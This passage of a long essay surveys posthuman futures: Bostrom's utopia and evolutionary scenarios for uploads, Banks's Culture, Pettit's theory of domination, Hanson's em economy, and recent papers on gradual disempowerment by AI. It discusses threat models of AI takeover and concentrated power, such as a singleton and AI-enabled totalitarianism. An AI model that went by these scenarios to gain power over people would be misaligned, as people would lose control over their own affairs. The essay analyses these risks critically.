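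Bostrom leaves that question aside, along with cost, risk and social consequences. He assumes a society that suits its posthuman members about as well as present society suits humans. In *Letter from Utopia* (2008), he makes the same case as fiction, through a letter to humanity from one of its possible future selves. The letter urges three changes:

- Secure life, by defeating disease and above all ageing, and eventually by moving minds to more durable media.
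- Expand cognition beyond that of any human genius, so that people can perceive kinds of beauty they now lack the senses for.
- Elevate well-being, by cultivating new joys as well as removing misery.

The letter's writer is most cautious about the last of these. He warns that every emotion has a function, so careless editing could do damage, and that "fools will build fools' paradises". He declines to give political advice, although he grants that politics may be decisive.

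### What is left to do when machines do everything better

Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about life after all of this has gone well. Hammerton (2024), in a review, explains the book's distinction between shallow and deep redundancy. In shallow redundancy, people no longer need to work. A retired teacher with a good pension is in roughly this position, though she still has to exercise to stay fit and study if she wants to learn Greek. In deep redundancy, she doesn't need to exercise or study, because tiny robots condition her muscles while she sleeps and a machine edits Greek into her brain.

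Bostrom thinks shallow redundancy is fairly easy to live with. Schools could stop preparing children for jobs and teach them to enjoy conversation, nature, sport and the arts. Agatonović (2025) is less confident, because work has traditionally been a way for people to realise themselves. The leisure would also have to survive economic competition, which Bostrom assumes is absent from his solved world.

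Bostrom responds to deep redundancy with what The Independent describes as "five rings of defence" against futility. One is pleasure, which future technology could supply without the squalor of drugs. Another is the content of experience: people with enhanced minds could spend centuries appreciating art or physics, even if machines had made all the discoveries. People could also do things for their own sake, or adopt an artificial purpose, as climbers do when they climb Everest even though a helicopter could take them.

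The remaining defence is entanglement with other people and their traditions. Even a machine that makes better scarves can't make one that a grandfather knitted. Scott Alexander, in *Book Review*, gives the example of a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her, which no robot can do for them. This is the strongest of the defences because the value depends on who acts, however good machines become. But it is also quite narrow. A nurse's patients mostly want to get well, and few would choose to wait for her if a machine could heal them faster.

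Alexander doubts that even sport would survive. If scientists could work out from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much she could lift in two years, there would be little reason to hold the contest. He prefers Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones where utopia is switched off and a climber who falls really dies. But he asks what should happen if the climber, lying in a crevasse, shouts that he has changed his mind.

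Some philosophers think that a meaningful life must produce something of value. Bostrom discusses Thaddeus Metz's theory, on which people in deep utopia would fall short because machines would produce everything. He replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton objects that Bostrom neither defends this view against its rivals nor explains how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning. Alexander points out that most people don't transform society now, so they would have little to lose. But most people are needed by somebody, and deep redundancy threatens that more ordinary importance.

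### Human limits, boredom and choosing blind

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that what is good for a human depends on being human. As Lyreskog and McKeown (2022) explain in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, he thinks experiences far outside the normal range would mean less to us because we would be less able to engage with them. Such experiences might suit the transformed being but still be a bad choice for the human.

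Bostrom had considered a similar objection, that it would do a clover no good to turn into a rhododendron. He replied that plants have interests only in a metaphorical sense, while people can actually want to change. A farmer has reason to tend her crops, but that gives her no reason to remain a farmer. This reply works against the idea of a fixed human function, but less well for someone whose marriage and friendships matter more to her than any new ability. Bostrom concedes that becoming posthuman could be bad for a person with commitments she would have to break.

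Vinge also worried about boredom, and thought a mind that stopped growing would end up like a loop of tape. In 2008 Bostrom agreed that a very long life would need continued mental growth, but in *Deep Utopia* (2024) he is less worried. He writes that Shakespeare may stop offering anything new after some decades of study, but the 162,330th cup of tea, on your 200th birthday, may be as good as one you drank a century earlier. A mind that had stopped developing might be like a kaleidoscope, which keeps producing new patterns under fixed rules. Whether that is enough depends on temperament, which technology could alter. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor, reviewing the book, suspects that Bostrom worries too much about satisfying the values of present-day Western academics, and expects his own feelings about purpose to change greatly if he lives for millions of years.

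If values can change that much, it is hard to see how anyone could choose sensibly in advance. Lyreskog and McKeown draw on the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience, one that teaches you something you could not have known beforehand and changes what you care about. Parenthood is her best-known example. To choose rationally by your own values, you need to know roughly what an outcome would be like and how much you would value it. You cannot know either before a transformative experience. Some enhancements would be transformative, so nobody could rationally choose those enhancements on that basis. Lyreskog and McKeown add that astronauts still find the sight of Earth from space overwhelming after reading other astronauts' accounts of it, and that there are no accounts of what it is like to have an IQ of 500.

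They don't want to ban such enhancements, since people are free to become parents. Their argument also gives no reason to refuse, because someone who can't compare two lives can't rationally prefer the old one either. A defender of Bostrom could reply that people can change gradually and judge each step from close by. That helps, but each upgrade also changes the person who judges the next one, so someone deciding on her fifty-first has tastes that the first fifty gave her. Growing up changes a child's tastes in a similar way, but no company designs those adult tastes and then sells to them.

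### Living under kinder minds

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks imagined a society that has most of what Bostrom hopes for. His Culture is a civilisation of some thirty trillion people, spread across the galaxy in ships and huge artificial habitats. In *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks writes that its people live for 350 to 400 years, can switch off pain, and have glands that release mood-changing drugs on command. The Culture has no money or law, and nothing is compulsory. Neither people nor conscious machines are exploited, because machines too simple to be conscious do the drudgery.

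In Banks's Culture, superintelligent machines called Minds run the ships and most of the habitats. Humans aboard a starship are "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Anyone can call a referendum and everyone affected has one vote, but a machine usually carries out the result. Even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" to their guests. Banks thought people in such a society would hate to feel useless, so the Culture does good works among less advanced civilisations, which lets its citizens feel useful at second hand.

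Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, doesn't think that is enough. In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), he compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books, who defeats the White Witch while the child heroes contribute little. The Minds don't need the humans, yet "the humans need to be needed". Yudkowsky would either keep superintelligences out of the space where people make their lives or change people's emotions. He would prefer existing humans to grow gradually into Minds and then decide what sort of galaxy to create. He also wants the first superintelligence not to be conscious, if possible, so that its makers don't give the main role to a new kind of person before anyone has agreed to it.

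One commenter replied that some humans would want to grow much faster than the rest, and the first to finish would overshadow everyone else just as a Mind does. Another argued that people need the Minds to protect them from would-be tyrants. Both replies have force, because a speed limit on growth would need an enforcer stronger than anyone tempted to break it.

Yudkowsky's complaint is about importance rather than control. The Minds' brilliance might make human achievements feel trivial even if the Minds could never interfere with anybody. Conversely, a king's favourite general may win glorious wars and still be executed when the king's mood changes. *The Culture novels as a dystopia* objects to the control itself, describing the Minds' power over their citizens as absolute and the human agents' missions as a sham. A critic in The New Atlantis adds that the Culture's language quietly trains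 its speakers in correct opinions. Banks says that people may leave, but they lose access to the Culture's technology if they do.

### Freedom without a doorkeeper

The political philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom explains what might be wrong with absolute power even when whoever holds it is kind. Isaiah Berlin held that a person is free in a choice if nobody interferes with any of the options, which he pictured as open doors. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can close any door whenever he likes. Even if he never closes one, people get through only because he lets them. Pettit calls this domination, and defines freedom as its absence.

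His standard case is the slave of a kindly master. The slave may do as he pleases, but only as long as the master stays kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* adds the case of a slave who learns to read his master's moods and so avoids punishment more and more often. If freedom were just the absence of interference, getting better at pleasing his master would make him freer, which seems wrong.

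Critics reply that Pettit is only talking about security. If what matters is the likelihood of interference, a master who will certainly never interfere is no threat. This objection is stronger when the master is a machine. A human master can fall ill, lose his temper or leave his slaves to a cruel son, whereas engineers might one day build a Mind whose kindness was more reliable than any constitution. But somebody has to decide what counts as kindness. If the Mind thought a man would be better off forgetting his dead wife and he disagreed, its reliability would not reassure him.

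Having power over someone doesn't always mean dominating them. In an example of Pettit's, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at a day's notice, however much she pleads. Bob can then refuse her a drink, but he does so on her terms. Likewise, on this view, a government doesn't dominate citizens who share equally in controlling it. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), equal control is hard to achieve when a superintelligence governs, and people without effective means of contesting its decisions would be dominated even if it were perfectly benevolent.

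### A worked example

Suppose Ines is 210 years old. Microscopic machines in her blood repair her body, following instructions that a company sends every day. Without them she would age and die within months. The company's computers store her memories since the age of sixty. Nobody outside the company can inspect its software, and no other firm can run her memories. For 150 years the company has treated her perfectly. She paints, travels, argues about politics and is very happy.

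Berlin would say that all her options are open. But the company could interfere with her choices in any of the three ways Pettit lists. It could remove an option by stopping the daily instructions. It could attach a penalty, for instance by letting her campaign against the company but deleting her memories of her marriage if she did. Or it could misrepresent an option by giving her a false memory of having tried such a campaign and regretted it. She could not detect that last kind of interference, so even her belief that the company has always treated her well depends on the company.

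Pettit's practical test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The test depends on whether they have such a reason, not on how they feel. If the company adjusted Ines's emotions so that she never felt afraid of it, she would be as unfree as before.

The remedy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, is to make a master "less of a master" rather than a better person, by limiting either his power or other people's dependence on him. For Ines, that would require several changes:

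- Experts whom she chooses can inspect the software, and an independent archive holds a copy of her memories against which they can check for tampering.
- At least one unconnected provider can take over her body and memory without loss, and she keeps enough repair instructions in reserve to survive the move.
- The company can't cut her off or edit her mind without a key that she holds, much as Bob holds Andrea's key on Andrea's terms.
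- A court that the company doesn't control can hear her complaints and enforce its rulings, and Ines has an equal say in the government behind the court.

Ines would not have to give up the technology or learn to maintain it herself. A patient on dialysis depends completely on a machine, but she can change hospitals, and the manufacturer can't lawfully switch it off because she has criticised its products. Freedom in Pettit's sense comes in degrees and is one good among others, so Ines might reasonably prefer 150 happy years under the company's power to dying at sixty. Children benefit greatly from parents who have power over them, but they still gained when the law began to limit that power.

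The inspection is the hardest part to secure. If superintelligent machines wrote the software, human experts may not understand it, and Ines would need other machines to check it. Those machines would have to be independent of the company and willing to report against it. She could enlarge her own mind to understand more of the software herself, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky both recommend, but if the company supplied the enlargement, she would still be relying on its software for the inspection.

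## Competition among uploaded minds: Bostrom's two evolutionary scenarios

Ines knew which company had power over her, but a population of minds could lose most of what makes life worth living even if nobody had power over it, because minds that give those things up do better in the market than those that keep them. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes two ways this could happen once people can run as software.

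Bostrom is arguing against what he calls the Panglossian view, named after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. It holds that because evolution and then culture have produced ever more capable beings, people can trust the process to keep going in directions they would welcome. Bostrom thinks past progress is weak evidence for this. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, everyone able to consider the question would live on one of the remaining planets and look back on a long history of progress. He sees no strong reason either to expect the two scenarios or to rule them out, and asks what anyone could do if they turned out to be the default.

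### The Mindless Outsourcers

In this scenario, people first upload and copy themselves. Neuroscientists then learn to separate a mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Suppose a specialist firm does arithmetic faster than an uploaded accountant, so she rents its module and drops her own. She next hires a language module to put her thoughts into words, and later an executive module that scans her goals and runs her personal life better than she did. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and earn more, so she is under pressure to standardise whatever she has left.

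Bostrom compares uploads who keep their own functions to people who knit their own cardigans. They are free to do so, but they are less efficient and eventually lose out to those who outsource. Nobody forces the accountant to outsource, and each purchase serves the goals she has when she makes it. If she foresees where this leads and stops, her clients go to someone who didn't stop, so outsourcers still end up with the business.

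The result might be a rich and very sophisticated economy without any conscious beings. Bostrom's "uninhabited society" is like a corporation without staff, since people don't usually think a corporation feels anything beyond what its staff feel. He considers this a catastrophe because the machines aren't conscious, not because they have replaced flesh. He thinks a conscious mind on silicon matters as much as one made of neurons.

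That last step is the least certain. Chalmers's case for gradual replacement doesn't settle it, because the accountant's rented modules may work quite differently from what they replace. A colony of modules might be conscious in some unfamiliar way, and nobody has a way to test for that.

Minds might also never split into separate modules so neatly. Bostrom grants that a mathematics module may have to fit its language module so closely that common standards fail and human-sized bundles remain the most efficient unit. He cites the economist Ronald Coase, who explained that firms do some work in-house because finding, bargaining with and checking outside suppliers costs money. Similar costs could keep a mind's modules together. But neurons constrain the size and shape of a human mind, and it would be a coincidence if the most efficient bundle of software had the same size and shape. *Technology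 will destroy human nature* (2012) counts people's inability to become mindless outsourcers among the technical limits that have so far protected human nature.

### All work and no fun

In Bostrom's other scenario, the minds remain conscious but no longer do anything for its own sake. People want humour, love, games, art, dancing and friendship partly because wanting them helped their ancestors leave descendants. These desires may not help in a future economy, where the fittest life might be "non-stop high-intensity drudgery" aimed at improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

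Two hypothetical copies of the same woman each cost as much to run per day as they can earn in 22 hours. One works 22 hours a day, plays music for two, and breaks even. The other works all 24 and saves two hours' pay towards making another copy of herself. As the hard-working copies multiply, they compete for the same jobs and wages fall, until 24 hours' pay only just covers the cost of running a copy. The musician then goes into debt each day, so she has to give up music or stop running, even though no one has forbidden her to play.

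*Superintelligence 18*, a summary of part of Bostrom's later book, reports that he left open whether such workers would be miserable. Selection would probably favour minds that like working, and they would be free of some present sources of unhappiness, such as injury, but it is unclear whether happiness makes anyone work harder. Bostrom's concern in 2004 was the loss of worthwhile activities, which even happy workers would lack. They would resemble Vinge's contented signal processor, except that it was part of a larger mind, while they would work only to stay competitive.

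### Copying and subsistence

Wages have risen for two centuries because the economy has grown faster than the population. Bostrom thinks this is temporary. Human desires evolved in a world without contraception or sperm banks, and they no longer lead people to have as many children as they could. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm constantly, but hardly anyone does. People who want large families would eventually predominate. The Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control, average nine children per woman. Biology limits how fast such groups can grow, since a couple can have about one child a year and each child takes some fifteen years to mature.

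Uploads would escape the biological limits. A copy is an adult the moment it starts running, and Bostrom puts the potential doubling time at days or less. Resources can't keep pace, even if colonists spread out in every direction at the speed of light. They would be filling an expanding sphere, and the new space they reach each day grows with the sphere's surface, which means with the square of time. If one mind and its copies double daily, the two quantities compare like this:

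| Day | Minds descended from one | New space reached that day (day 1 = 1) | Minds per unit of new space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 100 | 10 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 400 | 2,600 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 900 | 1.2 million |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 1,600 | 690 million |

If we count all the space reached since the start, which grows with the cube of time, the figure for day 40 rises only to 64,000. The colonists would have found almost nothing, because in forty days light travels about a fortieth of the distance to the nearest star.

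No real population would follow the table for long, since every copy needs a computer to run on. The shortage of computers drives income down. Suppose running a mind costs $10 a day and a good accountant earns $100. A copy of her would earn $90 a day more than it costs to run, so she or a lender has a reason to make one. As more accountants compete for the work, the wage drops to $50, then $20. Copying remains profitable until the wage falls to $10, which is subsistence. Around 1800, Thomas Malthus argued similarly that higher wages would lead workers to have more surviving children, who would push wages back down. The economist Robin Hanson, who has modelled an upload economy in far more detail, shares Bostrom's expectation that wages would fall to subsistence.

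Self-copying would spread among uploads even if most people found the idea repellent. If one upload in a million copies itself daily, its copies do the same, and the others never copy themselves, the copiers equal the rest in number after twenty days and outnumber them a thousand to one after thirty.

A guaranteed income doesn't solve the problem if anyone may copy freely. Suppose a government promised every mind $10 a day, and one person's copies doubled in number daily. By day 40 it would owe them $11 trillion a day, roughly what the whole world economy now produces in a month. A treasury a thousand times larger would last only ten days longer. The government could stay solvent by giving each original person one income to share among all her copies, but then the copies of anyone who made too many couldn't afford to run. To protect them, it would have to forbid people to make copies they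 can't support. That law seems reasonable, and similar to the duties parents have now, but it gives the government control over reproduction.

### Whether play would survive as display

People and animals waste a great deal of effort by strictly economic standards. Biologists explain much of this as costly signalling. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can carry, so peahens can rely on it as a sign of health. Dancing, joking and writing poetry may work in a similar way. If so, even very competitive minds might keep doing these things to show that they have ability to spare.

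Bostrom doubts that extravagant display would survive among uploads. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads that copy themselves don't need. Uploads could also prove their abilities with less waste. A bank deciding on a loan looks at the applicant's accounts rather than his Rolex, and an auditor might one day inspect an upload's mind directly. Even if extravagant display survived, it might be worthless in itself. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people in north-west America, for example, rival chiefs destroyed huge amounts of their own property. Future minds might produce signals as lovely as a nightingale's song, or ones more like a toad's croak.

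Bostrom's point about auditing is his strongest because it applies even to minds that still court one another. But it holds only if an auditor can measure whatever matters. Wit and trustworthiness are hard to certify now, and people who work together still spend long evenings getting to know each other. If such qualities remained somewhat hard to certify, uploaded minds might still spend some time together for the same reason.

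### Losing everything or losing ground

Bostrom calls minds that keep consciousness and human-like interests "eudaemonic agents", from the Greek word for flourishing. Their rivals are fitness-maximisers, which do whatever most increases their numbers and resources. He describes two ways the eudaemonic agents could lose. They might run out of resources and die, or they might live on for ever, perhaps without falling in number, while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards zero.

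Bostrom considers both outcomes disasters, because the maximisers would use up matter and sunlight that could have supported lives worth living. But the difference between them is enormous for anyone who cares mainly about the people already there. A community of a million happy uploads with secure property would lose nothing it had, however many mindless factories filled the rest of the galaxy. Bostrom's better reason for worry is that the community's property might not stay secure. Property rights hold only while someone enforces them, and vastly richer neighbours could rob the community or buy laws that let them take what it owned.

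Bostrom wants to limit non-eudaemonic agents only when they threaten to take over the eudaemonic agents' living space. He does not want to eliminate them, because unconscious robots could make eudaemonic agents richer, much as other species benefit humans.

### Why Bostrom concludes that only a singleton would help

One response would be to prevent fitness-maximisers from arising. Uploads could rule out random mutation by checking each copy against the original, but minds also change by learning, growing and combining modules in new ways. Bostrom suggests "safety pacts", in which an upload appoints a trusted copy of herself to reverse any change that she would have rejected beforehand. This would partly answer the worry that each upgrade changes the mind that judges the next one. The pacts would not stop people who already put multiplying above everything else, and some such people surely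 exist.

Bostrom's alternative is to tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their human-like structure, so that outsourcing continues only where it brings the greatest gains. He doesn't trust the market to do this unaided. Eudaemonic agents face the danger of theft, and over the ages some might drift towards other values with nobody drifting back. A million people might also each want flourishing minds to exist in the far future, but each would see that her own contribution made no difference and spend the money on something else.

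A single country couldn't keep up such a tax for long. If it gave up some growth to protect music and friendship while its neighbour didn't, the neighbour would eventually have more wealth, more minds and more weapons. A government that saw this coming might abandon the policy before it happened. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control evolution, because it would have no competitors.

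Bostrom defines a singleton very broadly. The, term covers a world dictatorship, a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, and a shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement. His claim that only a singleton would work therefore means little more than that everyone must be permanently bound by the same rules. This follows almost directly from his premises, and it doesn't specify who would make the rules.

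It also depends on competition being as severe as he assumes. If defending a settlement took far fewer resources than attacking one, a slower-growing community could survive beside faster ones indefinitely. Bostrom himself describes how some eudaemonic agents could also reach safety by joining the winning side in a war and securing a permanent place in its alliance. He thinks this would lead to the same result with more loss and risk.

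### What the remedy could do to the people it protects

A singleton that regulated copying would need to know about every copy. Since an upload is a program, an unlicensed copy could run on any large enough computer, so inspectors would need to be able to look inside all of them. That access would also let them read the minds of the people running there. A regime with that power could enforce a modest rule about supporting one's copies, but it could also find every dissident and then copy, edit or pause them.

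The features that make a singleton effective against evolution would also make a bad one very hard to remove. Tyrannies have usually ended when they lost a war, ran out of money or lost a ruler whose heirs fought over the succession. A singleton faces no foreign army and no richer neighbour that could shelter exiles. An uploaded ruler needn't die, and the error-checking that keeps eudaemonic values from drifting would preserve a tyrant's values too. Bostrom requires that no internal challenge to the singleton's constitution can arise, which would be the singleton's worst feature if that constitution were unjust.

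Bostrom acknowledges in closing that a singleton would reduce some risks but might increase others, including the risk "that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent", and he leaves open which policies to promote now. The risk of oppression depends heavily on how the singleton is created. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought which expects that the first country to control superintelligence will be able to disarm all the others. The paper quotes a warning from Dan Hendrycks and others that such a country could use AI surveillance to build "an unshakable totalitarian regime". A singleton created by victory would have only the safeguards its winner chose, whereas a negotiated one would at least begin with several parties who had insisted on safeguards.

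In Pettit's terms, the citizens would need powers that the singleton couldn't revoke. For example, any change to the rules on copying could require approval from several independent bodies, none of which would need access to anyone's thoughts. This would make the singleton slower to respond to a new kind of fitness-maximiser, which is a serious drawback if the population can double in a day. Bostrom's remedy would bring uncontrolled competition under control, but the singleton would itself be a danger, so the remedy is an improvement only if the people under the singleton can control it.

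### Gradual disempowerment: the same pressure without uploads

Nobody can upload a mind yet, but a similar argument applies to ordinary AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose its influence without a sudden takeover. AI could weaken both the explicit control people have some of now, through voting and choosing what to buy, and the protection they get from economies and governments needing them to function.

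In the economy, firms that replace workers and managers with AI undercut firms that don't, so people lose their wages and then their part in economic decisions. In culture, machines produce more and more of what people read, watch and talk to. Ideas that left their followers unable to work or survive have tended to die out with them, but this check disappears when machines do the work. Governments can draw their revenue from AI, which gives them less reason to care what citizens want. Each loss makes the others worse. For example, companies that no longer need people can spend their money on influencing politics and culture, and a changed culture can make it seem natural to hand over still more to AI.

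States that live on oil are a common comparison. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments with oil income have little incentive to look after their people, and that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia, where the state has paid for generous public services while allowing its citizens very little say. Saudi Arabia is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, since people could be comfortable and still have no influence. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive the change if they are in place first.

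*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives the most detailed criticism. It points out that people would still own the machines, so if human labour became worthless, income would go to the owners of capital. If AIs earned their own wages, the Malthusian argument would apply to them: companies can quickly build more computers, so those wages would fall to subsistence. Copying that impoverishes uploads would therefore enrich human shareholders. The essay also questions why the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would compete until they lost power themselves, if truthful AI advisers were warning them. It guesses that a future in which everyone is disempowered, even though AI does what its makers intend, is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that doesn't do what its makers intend.

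Ownership may protect people less than this implies. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned most of the land and dominated Parliament, yet much of the new wealth went to others. Still, the criticism suggests that the likely victims are almost everyone outside a small elite, rather than humanity as a whole, which is hardly more reassuring for most people.

Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) objects that AIs would have to collude against humans, which Chinese and American AIs are unlikely to do. It adds that a lone individual has always been helpless against a united society, but societies hardly ever unite against one person. This is a good reply to the fear of a conspiracy, but a group can be displaced without one. The number of working horses collapsed because farmers each bought a tractor that was cheaper than using horses.

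Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the more damaging objection that these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. Real societies also push back. People who fear for their jobs and standing organise, and the expectation of powerful AI could set off serious conflict before the technology arrives. Gradual change gives them time to act, unlike a population of uploads that doubles every day. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore treats permanence as a separate condition. People must lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it, and dependence on AI doesn't by itself show that either has happened.

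Two other papers suggest why the resistance might fail. According to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), governments would keep responding to emergencies, such as the visible collapse of an industry, while slower losses went unnoticed. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process starts with culture, where people form the values they would need in order to object. Its main evidence is the effect of social media algorithms on politics, and researchers still dispute how large that effect is.

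*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers some direct evidence about individuals. The study analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for signs that users might come to hold false beliefs, or to judge and act against their own values. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word and tell them how long to wait before sending them. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm more favourably than average. The study can't show that people are losing influence over the economy or the state, but it shows people willingly handing over personal decisions, much as Bostrom's accountant did, and often liking the result.

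Although the technology has changed, the proposed remedies are still similar to Bostrom's. *Token Taxes* proposes taxing the tokens that AI models process, starting before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. Like Bostrom's tax on outsourcing, this has a weakness, because a country that taxed its AI heavily might lose business to one that didn't. The tax would therefore work best if the main AI powers agreed on it and could check that the others were collecting it.

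## An economy of copied minds: Robin Hanson's Age of Em

Bostrom was mainly interested in where competition among uploads might end, while Robin Hanson, a George Mason University economist who earlier spent nine years in AI research, has tried to work out what ordinary life would be like along the way. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) set out the idea in a few pages, and Hanson expanded it into a 2016 book, *The Age of Em*, "em" being his word for a brain emulation. The book covers details as small as the pipes that cool em cities and the words ems might swear with. According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, Hanson expects his analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and for at least 10% regardless.

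### Why ems would come first

Hanson supposed that designing a human-level intelligence from scratch might be one of the hardest problems people ever face, and that computers would match the brain's raw power long before anyone solved it. Emulating a brain would avoid this problem. He compared it to porting software, or moving a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer who knows the language a program is written in can port it without understanding how the program works. Similarly, neuroscientists who knew how each type of brain cell responds to its inputs could scan a brain, rebuild it in a computer and get a working mind, with little idea how the brain as a whole produces thought.

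Engineers in Hanson's scenario can copy a mind, speed it up or switch it off, but they can't redesign it much because they don't understand how it works. Ems would therefore stay psychologically human, and Hanson thinks he can predict their behavior from what economists already know about people.

### From one lawyer to a hundred million

In Hanson's 1994 example, someone offers to pay for a copy of an uploaded contract lawyer, and she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. Her wage then falls, for the same reason the uploaded accountant's did, to the lowest that any willing lawyer will accept.

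These invented numbers show how fast this could happen. Clients spend $100 billion a year on contract law, and a million human lawyers share it equally. Running an em costs $1,000 a year. One lawyer uploads, and her copies double every week. Human lawyers quit when their pay drops below $20,000 a year, because they can't live on less.

| Week | Em lawyers | Human lawyers | Annual pay of each |
|---|---|---|---|
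| 0 | 1 | 1 million | $100,000 |
| 16 | 66,000 | 1 million | $94,000 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 1 million | $49,000 |
| 22 | 4.2 million | 1 million, about to leave | $19,000 |
| 24 | 16.8 million | 0 | $6,000 |
| 26 | 67 million | 0 | $1,500 |
| 27 | 100 million | 0 | $1,000 |

After sixteen weeks, a human lawyer has lost 6% of her income, which she might put down to a slow quarter. Six weeks later, she can't make a living. Copying stops in week 27, because another em wouldn't earn enough to pay for its hardware. If an em works as well as a human, clients get a hundred times as much legal work for the same money. All of the $100 billion they spend goes to the owners of computers and power stations. If lower prices led clients to spend more on law, there would be more ems, but each would still earn about $1,000.

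Most people would refuse to work on those terms, but a willing few would be enough, as in Bostrom's scenario. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that Hanson expects a few hundred originals, perhaps as many as a thousand, to supply almost all the billions or trillions of ems. The first to upload would have a head start in experience and reputation. Hanson argued in 1994 that delaying the technology would therefore increase inequality, because computers would be cheaper by then and the earliest ems could fill nearly every job before anyone else uploaded.

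### Living on what you own

Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show that "all the humans lose their jobs, and the ems take the jobs". He expects humans to do well anyway, because they start out owning everything. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, and he assumes that an em economy would double every month. A person with $50,000 in shares that kept pace would have about $200 million after a year, while someone with no assets would still have nothing. In 1994, Hanson advised people to save, spread their investments widely, and if possible sell part of their future wages in exchange for other assets. He also suggested that governments could tax uploads to compensate the losers, though he noted that, counted per copy, this would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

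Hanson has two arguments for the monthly doubling. One is that a special 3D printer can already make about half of its own parts in three days, so even if the other half took ten times as long, it could reproduce itself in five weeks. The other is that farming and then industry each sped up growth by a large factor, and another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time down to between a week and a month. Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, finds both arguments very weak. In a review for Econlib, he points to hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning to natural resources, and says he would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. Two jumps are thin evidence for a third, and a printer that can copy itself still needs materials and a building. In a later post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson still expects a transition within the next few centuries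 after which the economy may double every few months or faster.

Human retirees depend on this growth much more than the rest of the scenario does. If Caplan is right about bottlenecks but copying minds is still cheap, wages would collapse anyway, and a $50,000 portfolio might take many years to grow large enough to live on.

The retirees also need to keep their property. Hanson hopes ems would respect it for the same reasons workers today don't rob pensioners: everyone relies on the same laws, and ems would have retirees of their own. Caplan answers that em generations would pass very quickly. He estimates that if each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing what humans own, the risk would be around 40% in a single calendar year. That figure assumes about a hundred generations a year. At a thousand times human speed and thirty years to a generation, a year would contain only 33, and the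 risk would be about 15%, still far too high for retirees to rely on their property.

Hanson's 1994 paper gives another reason to worry. He argued there that violence is more common between groups that live apart, and that the best way to keep the peace would be to let uploads live and work among ordinary people. In the book, though, humans live far from the em cities, and most ems think too fast to talk with them.

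### Speed, short lives and slow retirement

An em's speed depends on how much hardware it rents. At a thousand times human speed, it would do 2.7 years of thinking in a day, and an hour's flight would feel like six weeks. Hanson calculated in 1994 that a robot body 7 millimetres tall could keep up with a mind running 260 times faster than normal, using about 16 watts and getting hot enough to glow. Since a thousand times the speed costs roughly a thousand times as much, fast ems wouldn't be richer per hour of experience. They would run fast mainly because their jobs required it.

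Many ems would also live very briefly. Hanson calls a copy made for one task a "spur". People lose about 0.1% of their mental performance with each minute of work and recover 1% with each minute of rest, so he expects many tasks, and the spurs that do them, to last about an hour. In Alexander's example, a hospital saves a surgeon em after a good night's sleep. A fresh copy operates until it is tired, finishes the operation and ends. The hospital then starts another, so no copy needs to sleep again. An em could also spend every day on holiday and make a thousand copies each morning, which would work for 24 hours and then end. Each copy would remember a life of leisure, although 99.9% of the hours lived by the em and its copies would be work.

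Hanson expects ems to see the end of a spur as something like being too drunk to remember a party. Whether they would be right depends on whether a person can survive as a copy, which brain-preservation practitioners already dispute. Ems who held this belief would have an economic advantage even if it were false, because those who thought of a spur's end as death would turn down the work.

An em with small savings could retire by slowing down. In Alexander's example, running at normal speed costs $100 a year and the em has $10. At a thousandth of that speed it would need only ten cents a year, which a bond paying 1% would cover indefinitely, and it would experience about one week every nineteen years. If its $10 instead doubled in a month, as Hanson's growth rate would allow, the gain would more than pay for that month at normal speed. The bigger problem for slow retirees is how quickly the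 world would change around them. Hanson thinks the whole era might last only a year or two before something else, probably advanced AI, replaced it, and a retiree at a thousandth of human speed would live through all of that in less than a day.

### Whether an em's life would be good

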